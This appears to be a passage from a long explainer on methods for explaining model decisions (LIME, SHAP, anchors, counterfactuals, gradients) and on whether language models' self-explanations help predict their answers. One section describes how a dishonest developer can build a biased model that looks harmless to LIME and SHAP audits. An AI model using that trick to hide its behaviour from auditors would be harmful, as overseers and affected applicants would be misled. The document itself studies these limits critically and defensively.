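In a very narrow neighbourhood, only people who differ from her in one fact affect the fit. A steady income then adds 0.2, because her score of 0.3 would fall to 0.1 without it, and a clean record would add 0.5. If all four kinds of applicant count equally, the ranking reverses, with a steady income adding 0.4 and a clean record 0.3. The two effects are equal, at 0.35 each, when people who differ in one fact get a weight of 0.6 and people who differ in both get 0.36. Nothing about the loan decision determines how wide the neighbourhood should be.

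The equal-weight line also misses every score in the table by 0.1 and would give our applicant 0.4 instead of 0.3. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user. Lundberg and Lee derive different weights for the same kind of regression. With these weights, the line passes through the applicant's real score and the regression produces SHAP values. KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating SHAP values, is based on this regression.

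LIME can still reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program might therefore fail on messages from other sources, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

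The features used in an explanation also limit what it can show. For photographs, LIME switches patches of similar pixels on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro".

### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule that fits the applicant, and the model makes the same decision for most other people who fit it. Its precision is the share of people fitting the rule who get that decision, and its coverage is the share of all applicants who fit the rule.

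For our applicant, the rule "no clean record, so refused" has a precision of 1, because the bank refuses everyone without a clean record. Its coverage is 0.5 if the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The rule "steady income, so refused" has the same coverage but a precision of only 0.5. Adding her income to the first rule would keep the precision at 1 and cut the coverage to 0.25. If we required less precision, the best anchor might have no conditions at all, since the bank refuses 75% of all applicants.

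Unlike a SHAP value, this anchor gives her direct information about other people. It shows that nobody without a clean record gets a loan, with or without a steady income. She can't conclude that a clean record would have been enough for her, because the same rule would hold at a bank that refuses everyone.

A decision can have more than one good anchor. For an applicant with neither a clean record nor a steady income, "no clean record" and "no steady income" each have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. A program that reports only one of them leaves out one of the applicant's two obstacles.

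### Counterfactuals

For our applicant, the counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with a clean record. No other single change would have worked, so this is the nearest one.

With real inputs, "nearest" is harder to define. The applicant who needed 3,000 euros less debt might also have got the loan with 2,000 euros more income, and which change is smaller depends on how the bank compares debt with income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists several standards for a good counterfactual, including closeness to the original case, realism, and few changed features. Methods designed to meet different standards can produce very different counterfactuals, and even one method can produce several for the same person.

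Günther and colleagues distinguish a guaranteed nearest change from one that a search happened to find. If 3,000 euros is guaranteed to be the smallest debt reduction that works, the applicant also learns that 2,000 euros would not have been enough. Without the guarantee, she learns only that someone with 3,000 euros less debt would have been approved, and a reduction of 500 euros might have been enough. Programs usually search near the applicant, for instance by following the slope of the score until the decision changes, so their answers come without a guarantee.

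### Gradients and integrated gradients

For inputs that vary continuously, the simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each input. To try it on the loan model, let i be the share of the past year that an applicant spent in work and r the share of payments she made on time. This formula reproduces all four original scores:

score = 0.1 + 0.2i + 0.1r + 0.4ir

At our applicant's values, i = 1 and r = 0, the slope is 0.2 for income and 0.5 for the record, the same as LIME's result in a very narrow neighbourhood. The slopes show which input would change the score fastest if it moved slightly.

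A gradient can understate the importance of an input that has already had its full effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output increases by 0.993 as x rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, which would make x seem almost irrelevant.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input and following a straight path to the actual one. Each feature's attribution is the difference between its actual and baseline values, multiplied by its average slope along the path. The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, and they depend heavily on the baseline:

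- If the baseline is an applicant with neither advantage, income gets +0.2 and the record gets 0.
- If the baseline is an applicant with both, income gets 0 and the record gets −0.5.
- If the baseline is halfway between them (i = r = 0.5), income gets +0.15 and the record gets −0.20, the same as SHAP.

In the first case, the record gets zero attribution because neither our applicant nor the baseline has a clean one. That is correct for this comparison, even though a clean record is what she needed. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists the belief that zero attribution means irrelevance among the common misreadings of these methods.

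### Similar cases and training data

The bank could also explain its decision using past borrowers instead of features. The simplest method finds the borrowers most similar to the applicant and shows how their loans turned out. As with the doctor's similar past cases, the applicant learns nothing about the model if the program compares only the facts on the application forms. If the program compares activations, the numbers a neural network computes while processing each person, it finds borrowers whom the network represents similarly to the applicant.

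Another approach measures how her score would have changed if a particular borrower had been missing from the training data. Suppose the loan model's scores are repayment rates, and the bank's records contain ten borrowers who, like her, had a steady income and no clean record. Three of them repaid, so her score is 0.3. Without one of those three, it would be 2/9, or about 0.22. Without one of the seven who defaulted, it would be 3/9, or about 0.33. No single borrower determined her refusal, and the bank would have had to leave out four of the defaulters for her score to reach 0.5.

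In this model, only borrowers of the applicant's own kind affect her score. In a neural network, any training example can shift weights that affect everyone's score, and retraining the network once for each example would usually take too much computation. Researchers instead use influence functions, which estimate each example's effect from gradients. These estimates can help an engineer find a wrongly recorded default, but they give the applicant little she can act on.

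### When methods disagree

The feature attributions above differ even for a model with two inputs. The table shows how much each fact raised or lowered our applicant's score according to each calculation.

| Method | Steady income | No clean record |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all four kinds equally common | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| SHAP, 90% of applicants have a clean record | +0.19 | −0.36 |
| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | +0.2 | −0.5 |
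| LIME, equal weights | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with having neither | +0.2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with having both | 0 | −0.5 |

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers are not comparable across methods, but they expected the methods to agree on which features matter most and in which direction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing the same loan in another.

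Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods often shared many of their top five features, but this is weak evidence of agreement because there were only seven features, so any two sets of five must share at least three.

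Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features, and severe on news articles. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when ranking individual pixels.

On the COMPAS data, integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and both disagreed with the plain gradient. Some of this pattern follows from how the methods are calculated. In the loan model, multiplying slopes by values gives +0.2 for income and 0 for the record, the same scores as integrated gradients when the baseline has neither advantage, while the plain gradient ranks the record first.

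Sarpong and Commey reply that attribution methods compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". Before calling two results a substantive disagreement, they would check that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline, treat missing features the same way and have little sampling error. By that standard, the table contains no substantive disagreement. SHAP and integrated gradients from the halfway applicant do make the same comparison, and they give the same numbers.

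Bordt and colleagues start from the same disagreement between methods but are much more critical. Researchers present all these methods as ways to find which features were important for a prediction. If the results differ this much, the methods can't all be measuring the same kind of importance, and a user doesn't know which kind any of them measures. They argue that counterfactuals and anchors do better because it is clear which everyday question each one answers. They compare explanations to statistics such as the mean and the median, which both summarise incomes correctly and have well-understood limitations.

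These two positions are compatible. Attributions can conflict without any of them being wrong, but whoever presents one has to say what it compares. If a bank tells an applicant "your record counted for −0.20" without saying what the comparison was, the applicant can't tell what the number means.

Even specialists struggle to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem when engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables. Decision-makers want to know how the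 prediction would change if they did something feasible, which the ranking doesn't show.

Some disagreement is also noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how SHAP and LIME respond when a model receives age in bins instead of exact years. LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. SHAP's number for age tended to move with the model's output, while LIME's hardly did. That could be because LIME measures a slope, which need not change when the whole output shifts, or because noise hid a real effect in LIME's results. The experiment could not separate these possibilities.

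Later researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement or make use of it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool that displays several explanations together, and recommends treating agreement as a sign of robustness and disagreement as a reason to investigate. This is a sensible rule, but methods can also agree because they miss the same thing. In the loan model, for example, two methods assign no importance to our applicant's record.

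### Saliency maps and random weights

The defence that methods answer different questions works only if a method's output depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered in an image. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and drew a new map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so the map for a photograph of a bird should change.

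Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. But the map from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, failed in the same way. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

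With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed completely. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't tell by looking at a map whether it reflects what a model has learned.

The researchers also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so an observer could easily have mistaken its map for a sensible explanation.

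Later work made the randomisation test less decisive. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps never resemble each other. They also showed that a good explanation should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake remains irrelevant however much the later layers are scrambled. When they blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than several gradient methods that had passed the randomisation test. They also cite evidence that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the positive and negative signs.

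*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for a random network. An ordinary photograph often has one object in the middle, so a map that traces the object's outline looks plausible for almost any model.

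Binder and colleagues' argument about early layers does not explain why a map would stay similar when every layer is random, so the original finding is still a reason for caution about Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs. But a method that passes the test isn't necessarily good, and one that partly fails may still be useful.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) found that even the way a method divides up an image can make its maps look stable. It applied the randomisation test to LIME, KernelSHAP and newer methods. On two of the networks, the LIME and KernelSHAP maps kept much of their visual structure after full randomisation, although the ranking of the pixels changed a great deal. Both methods had taken their patches from the photograph itself, so the outlines did not depend on the network.

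### Harmless explanations of a biased model

LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on artificial inputs, including combinations of features that rarely or never occur in real life, so their explanations may reflect the wrong part of the model's behaviour. Two models can agree about every real applicant and still receive different explanations because they differ on the artificial inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines a related problem by applying SHAP to different models whose predictions match.

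Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this gap. They built models that decided real cases entirely by race or gender but behaved harmlessly on the artificial inputs that the explanation methods use. They tested these models on data about re-arrest, violent crime and German loans, and reported that the LIME and SHAP explanations did not flag race or gender as important for any test case.

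The attack shows what a model's builder can do when they expect an audit, but not how often anyone does this. It also works against particular ways of generating inputs. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one defence. Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting the methods to realistic inputs. This usually requires a second model to generate them, which someone must also check.

Bordt and colleagues would not use explanations to certify fairness. If a regulator wants to know whether a bank treats men and women differently, it can apply established fairness measures directly to the bank's decisions. An explanation may then help the bank's engineers find the source of any difference.

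## When does an explanation of one decision tell you anything about the model?

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can make a biased model's explanations look harmless. But even an honest explanation may fit many different models, and the person who receives it can't tell which of them the bank uses. She learns less about the bank's model when more models would have produced the same explanation.

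Günther and colleagues made this idea precise in the paper that the tautological explanation comes from (also titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*). They proved that, by their definition, several popular kinds of local explanation give no information about the model unless the user knows the model is simple or gets an extra guarantee with the explanation.

### Counting the models that remain

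Let F be the set of all models that a person considers possible before she sees the explanation. It might contain every decision tree with at most three levels of questions, or every function that a neural network can compute. The bank's real model f is somewhere in F, and the applicant's data is x₀. The prediction narrows F down to:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

The explanation, written E(f, x₀), narrows it further:

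F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model in F_predict, and informative if F_explain is also less complex than F_predict. Günther and colleagues need this stricter condition because an explanation can rule out a few odd models and still leave nearly every kind of behaviour possible.

They use Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory. Draw n applicants at random and flip a coin for each one to assign a label of +1 or −1. Then search the set for the function whose outputs best match these meaningless labels. The Rademacher complexity of a set G is the average quality of the best match:

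Rₙ(G) = average of [ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th applicant and σᵢ is her coin flip. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because each coin flip is equally likely to match its output or differ from it.

In the two-input loan model, suppose the applicant with a steady income and no clean record considers all 16 possible rules for approving (+1) or refusing (−1) the four kinds of applicant. If the four kinds are equally common and n = 1, the complexity is 1, because some rule matches whatever label the coin gives.

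Her refusal leaves eight possible rules. One draw in four is of her kind, and all eight rules agree on that kind, so the match there averages zero and the complexity falls to 0.75. If the bank adds that she would have got the loan with a clean record, four rules remain. They agree on two of the four kinds, so the complexity falls to 0.5. This counterfactual is informative because it lowers the complexity, whereas repeating that she was refused would have left it at 0.75.

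### What a gradient can rule out

With continuous inputs, the result depends much more on F. Suppose the model uses only income, and the applicant learns her score and the gradient at her income.

If F contains only straight lines, a point and a slope determine the model completely. F_explain then contains a single function and has a complexity of 0. The same holds for a linear model with any number of inputs.

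Now suppose the line may have tiny wiggles, such as an added term of 0.001 × sin(10,000x). This term never moves the score by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −10 and +10. The gradient at her income therefore depends mostly on where her income falls on a wiggle. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for this set of models, even though every model in the set is almost a straight line.

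A decision tree gives the same output to everyone at the same endpoint, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant and undefined exactly at a split. For trees with up to three levels, telling an applicant that her gradient is zero is non-trivial because it rules out the trees that split at exactly her income. But for each tree it rules out, another splits a tiny distance away and treats everyone else in the sample identically. Ruling out these trees therefore doesn't change the complexity, so the explanation is uninformative.

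The proof for the set of all differentiable functions is similar. We start with a function g that gives the applicant the right score and matches the coin-flip labels as well as possible. In almost every draw, none of the randomly drawn people has exactly her inputs, so some small ball around her contains none of them. We replace g with the bank's model f close to her, keep g outside the ball, and join the two smoothly in between. The new function has the same gradient as f at x₀, so it belongs to F_explain, and it matches the labels exactly as well as g did. F_explain is therefore as complex as F_predict.

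The trick requires functions that can change very quickly inside a small ball. Limiting the slope isn't enough to prevent it, because the slope could still change abruptly. Also limiting how fast the slope changes makes the gradient informative, because the gradient then constrains the scores of people near the applicant.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Although SHAP averages over many people instead of looking at one point, a SHAP explanation with d features gives only d equations about 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages. With 20 features, that is 20 equations and more than a million unknowns.

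SHAP values, as the usual software computes them, depend on the model's overall average and on its scores for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any finite sample using branches narrow enough to exclude all those inputs. The rest of the tree can then be set to produce whatever SHAP values the bank reported.

The result holds even for additive models, where SHAP recovers exactly how far each feature's curve lies above or below its average at the applicant's values. If the curves can jump anywhere, the height of the income curve at 30,000 euros doesn't limit its height at 30,001.

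The table summarises the main results.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The slope and its rate of change have known limits, or the polynomial's degree and coefficients do |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
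| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | It covers a positive share of people, even if the tree has any depth |
| Counterfactual from a search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the score has a known maximum slope and the user also learns the new score |
| Guaranteed nearest counterfactual | | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

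The maximum slope is usually called a Lipschitz constant. If a score can change by at most 0.01 per thousand euros and the approval threshold is 0.5, then a score of 0.55 for one applicant guarantees approval for anyone within 5,000 euros of that applicant.

Anchors with a precision of 1 and guaranteed nearest counterfactuals remain informative for very large sets of models because they determine the decision for a whole region of inputs. A counterfactual from an ordinary search determines it at only one point, and with continuous inputs a random applicant has no chance of landing exactly there. In the two-input loan model, each point represents a quarter of all applicants, so an ordinary counterfactual was enough to be informative.

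Another way to restore informativeness is to check how much the explanation changes for nearby inputs. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast explanations vary within it. A locally stable gradient is informative for all differentiable functions with a maximum slope, although the gradient alone is not.

### Can a user do better than guessing?

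*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any rule for reading feature attributions can reliably answer a specific question, such as whether a higher income would raise the applicant's score.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline. In an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

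Suppose a rule tries to detect models in which more income lowers the score. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects such a model, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly clears a model in which more income raises the score. Bilodeau and colleagues take each probability for the model on which the rule does worst, and prove that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

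A model with one feature, income, shows why. By completeness, the attribution must equal the applicant's score minus the average, say 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05. Two models can share this score and average even if scores around her income rise with income in one and fall in the other, as long as their scores for much richer or poorer people differ by the right amount. Both models then give her income an attribution of −0.05. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near the applicant is compatible with any attribution, provided that F contains functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent.

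This proof changes the model away from the applicant and leaves it alone nearby, the reverse of Günther and colleagues' proof for gradients. SHAP can hide how the model behaves near the applicant because it mixes in so much of the model's behavior further away. A gradient reflects too small a region to predict that more distant behavior. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient correctly answers whether a sufficiently small change matters, a question on which SHAP and integrated gradients can fail.

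They recommend deciding what you want to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the input. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this after five random trials, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

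### Are real models this irregular?

These theorems cover even models that no bank would build on purpose. A trained model might be much smoother than the worst case, so the explanation might be a good guide to it in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ordinary neural networks, using five tabular datasets (including credit approvals) and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 test cases and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests, both at finding which direction of change raised the output and which features had a strong effect. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because those networks were fairly simple. On images, every method was close to guessing.

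The result on direction is weaker evidence of irregularity than it seems. The test treated a high SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model, the SHAP value for income is the weight on income multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average income. Someone who earns less than average gets a negative value even if earning more would raise the output. If half the applicants are below average, the test's interpretation does no better than guessing, even for a linear model.

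Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, which fits the same account, since hardly any values fall below the minimum. The experiment therefore shows that a common way of reading attributions fails on real models, but it does not show that those models are as jagged as the theorems allow.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct examples. In one, a counterfactual for a random forest recommends longer working hours, but working even longer would bring back the refusal. In another, about heart disease, otherwise similar patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Günther and colleagues accept that a bank is unlikely to choose such a strange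 model, but say the applicant can't take this for granted.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that feature attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no full ranking of them can be both faithful to the model and stable across retraining. Two equally accurate models may differ in which of two features they rely on more, so for someone asking about one particular model, a change in the ranking may be correct.

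Günther and colleagues also assume that software calculates every explanation exactly. *The Query Channel* (2026) finds that even when a simple, valid explanation exists, LIME and KernelSHAP may fail to recover it from the randomly altered inputs they use.

### What the definition leaves out

F assigns no probabilities to its models, so a bizarre model counts as much as an ordinary one. A loan officer who thinks that 99% of banks use fairly smooth models could learn a lot from a gradient, even if she can't rule out the other 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by drawing models at random from a family of very simple curves. For some baselines, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time but less than half the time, so on average it predicts the slope's sign better than a coin flip.

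The definition can also classify an explanation as uninformative when it helps users make good predictions. Suppose the bank says that 95% of people without a clean record get refused. If trees can have any depth, this anchor is uninformative, because the exceptions could include every person in any finite sample. But a randomly chosen new applicant without a clean record still has a 95% chance of being refused. SHAP values also count as uninformative for the same set of trees, even though they let the applicant work out the model's average score. Günther and colleagues' conclusion that users can't deduce "any tangible information" from such explanations is therefore too strong.

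With simple models, conversely, an explanation can be formally informative even when it tells the user very little. A counterfactual is formally informative about a decision tree of limited depth, but the proof uses only the fact that the counterfactual fixes the label at one more point, which leaves one fewer endpoint for fitting everything else. A tree with 30 levels can have more than a billion endpoints, so nobody would notice the loss of one. Günther and colleagues say that the next step is to measure how much information an explanation gives, and that they don't yet know what limit on a gradient's rate of change would make it useful in practice.

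A more basic objection is that the applicant asked only why the bank refused her, not how the model behaves in other cases. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods get their answers by running the model on other inputs, so the answers depend on how it behaves there. They also doubt that anyone can formally judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation.

Their reply is convincing for attributions, which have no meaning without a comparison to other inputs, but less convincing for counterfactuals. The bank's statement that a clean record would have got her the loan is true and answers her question, whatever the model does with everyone else. But she will have difficulty using the answer, because her other circumstances will rarely stay exactly the same.

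In a talk that the computer scientist Jessica Hullman described in 2023, von Luxburg, who co-wrote both papers on informativeness, argued that researchers can guarantee good explanations mainly for models simple enough to understand without them. The later theorems don't quite support this. A decision tree with ten levels has limited depth but too many endpoints to read, and some accurate image classifiers have gradients that change slowly. An applicant may also need an explanation of a very simple model if the bank keeps it secret.

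### Explanations that cover a region

The 2026 paper on explanation cards proposes a practical use of the theory. An explanation card adds a plain statement of where the explanation holds and what the user can conclude from it.

Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and gives her a counterfactual explanation, advising her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a larger balance would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but the counterfactual guarantees neither. It also doesn't guarantee that the bank would give similar people the same advice, which she may assume as well.

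They prove that a counterfactual is informative if it stays valid throughout a region around the suggested point, or if the same change works for everyone in a region around the applicant. A counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative. Knowing only that larger increases would also work does not make it informative.

One sample card explains a decision tree trained on German credit data. It tells an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. The advice remains valid as long as the savings are above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also says the bank gives the same advice to similar applicants younger than 26.5.

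Cards for SHAP are harder to write. SHAP values become informative if they vary little enough within a region that contains a positive share of people, but even stable values can mislead. In one heart disease example, the plotted SHAP values rose with age, although making one patient older with everything else fixed would have lowered her predicted risk. Changing her age also changed the SHAP values of her other features, which the plot didn't show. The card therefore adds a band showing how much the prediction changes when age varies for each patient in the region. If the band is wide, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age.

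A card can show that an explanation is useless, for example because the region around a counterfactual is too small for anyone to reach, but it can't fix the explanation. The applicant also has to rely on the provider to calculate the region honestly, since checking it requires access to the model. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misreadings.

Regions are harder to find when inputs vary in size, as texts and molecules do. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, study explanations that select part of an input and guarantee that every input containing that part gets the same label. If a review that says only "great" is positive and one that says "not great" is negative, no part of the positive review can guarantee its label. They found such conflicts in nine of ten datasets of texts, proteins and molecules. In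 a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, 14% of the molecules were part of a larger one with a different label.

When a model takes a fixed list of inputs, as on a loan form, such a guarantee always exists, because the bank can cite the applicant's entire form. But if the form includes exact amounts, that guarantee covers only identical applicants, so the applicant learns nothing beyond the refusal.

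## Do a language model's explanations of itself help others predict what it will do?

An explanation may help someone predict how a model will treat other applicants even if it guarantees nothing about them. Researchers who study language models (neural networks that produce text) usually measure this help directly, by asking an observer to predict the model's answer to a new question and checking whether an explanation improves the prediction.

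Language models also differ from the loan model in that they can explain themselves. A user can ask one why it judged a patient to be at risk and get a fluent paragraph in reply. Such a self-explanation can sound convincing even if it doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

### How the prediction test works

Suppose a language model reads a description of a 45-year-old man with chest pain, answers that he doesn't have heart disease, and explains why. An observer sees the description and the answer, but not the explanation, and predicts the model's answer for a second patient, who is over 60 but otherwise identical. She then reads the explanation and predicts again. The researchers check both predictions against the model's actual answer. If the model gave the first patient's age as a main reason, her second prediction should be more reliable. The simulatability gain is her accuracy with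 explanations minus her accuracy without them, measured over many such pairs of patients.

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed judging explanations by whether people can use them to predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal did this in 2020 by having people predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing explanations. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the altered-question version to large language models, but they measured accuracy only when observers had the explanation, so their scores don't separate what the explanation added from what observers would have guessed without it.

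Altering the question matters because an explanation usually reveals the answer it explains. The vacuous sentence about mushrooms revealed the model's answer, but it would be little help in predicting the answer to a different question.

An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

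normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, they close 30% of the 0.30 gap to perfect accuracy. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also scores 30%, although it adds only three correct predictions per hundred. A score of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanations, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made her less accurate.

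### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from five families, including some of the strongest available in January 2026. They drew questions from seven datasets. In six, each question describes a person and requires a yes/no prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon leave, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The seventh contains dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. For the six datasets about people, the researchers made each altered question from a second real record that differed from the first in at most two features. They used 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets, or 7,000 in all.

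The observers were five other language models, which Mayne and colleagues call predictors. Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and the plain gain from 4 to 11 percentage points. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
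|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but beyond a modest size the gain stopped rising consistently. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score, 37%, even though it answered only 53% of the questions about people correctly. This is possible because the test measures information about the model, and an explanation can show how a model will misjudge the next patient.

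The gain also varied by subject, from an average of 43% on diabetes to 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30%, meaning that predictions were worse with its explanations than without them.

Some of the gain came from predictors less often expecting a model's answer to change when it didn't. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without the explanation expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. The stronger predictors made this mistake less often without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

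### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation might help predict a model's behavior because it lists sensible considerations, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest reason, while Sonnet pointed to her low pay for her age and education. A second employee had a higher degree and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

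On average the difference was much smaller. It was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose self-explanations had a normalised gain of 35.9%, against 31.7% for explanations from outsiders. It was smallest for Gemma, at 35.0% against 33.2%. In every family, outsiders' explanations achieved at least 88% of the gain from self-explanations, so most of what the predictors learned was what any competent model would have written about the case.

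Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to privileged self-knowledge, which is information about a model that only the model itself can access. Some of it might come from private notes that a model writes before answering, but the Gemma models write no such notes and still had a small advantage. I think the advantage could also arise without the model examining itself, because training that makes a model weigh job tenure heavily may also make it write about tenure. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of privileged access when they trained a second model on the same evidence about the first.

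### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. An explanation can meet this definition even if the predictors were also wrong without it, so the count probably includes some cases where the question was simply hard.

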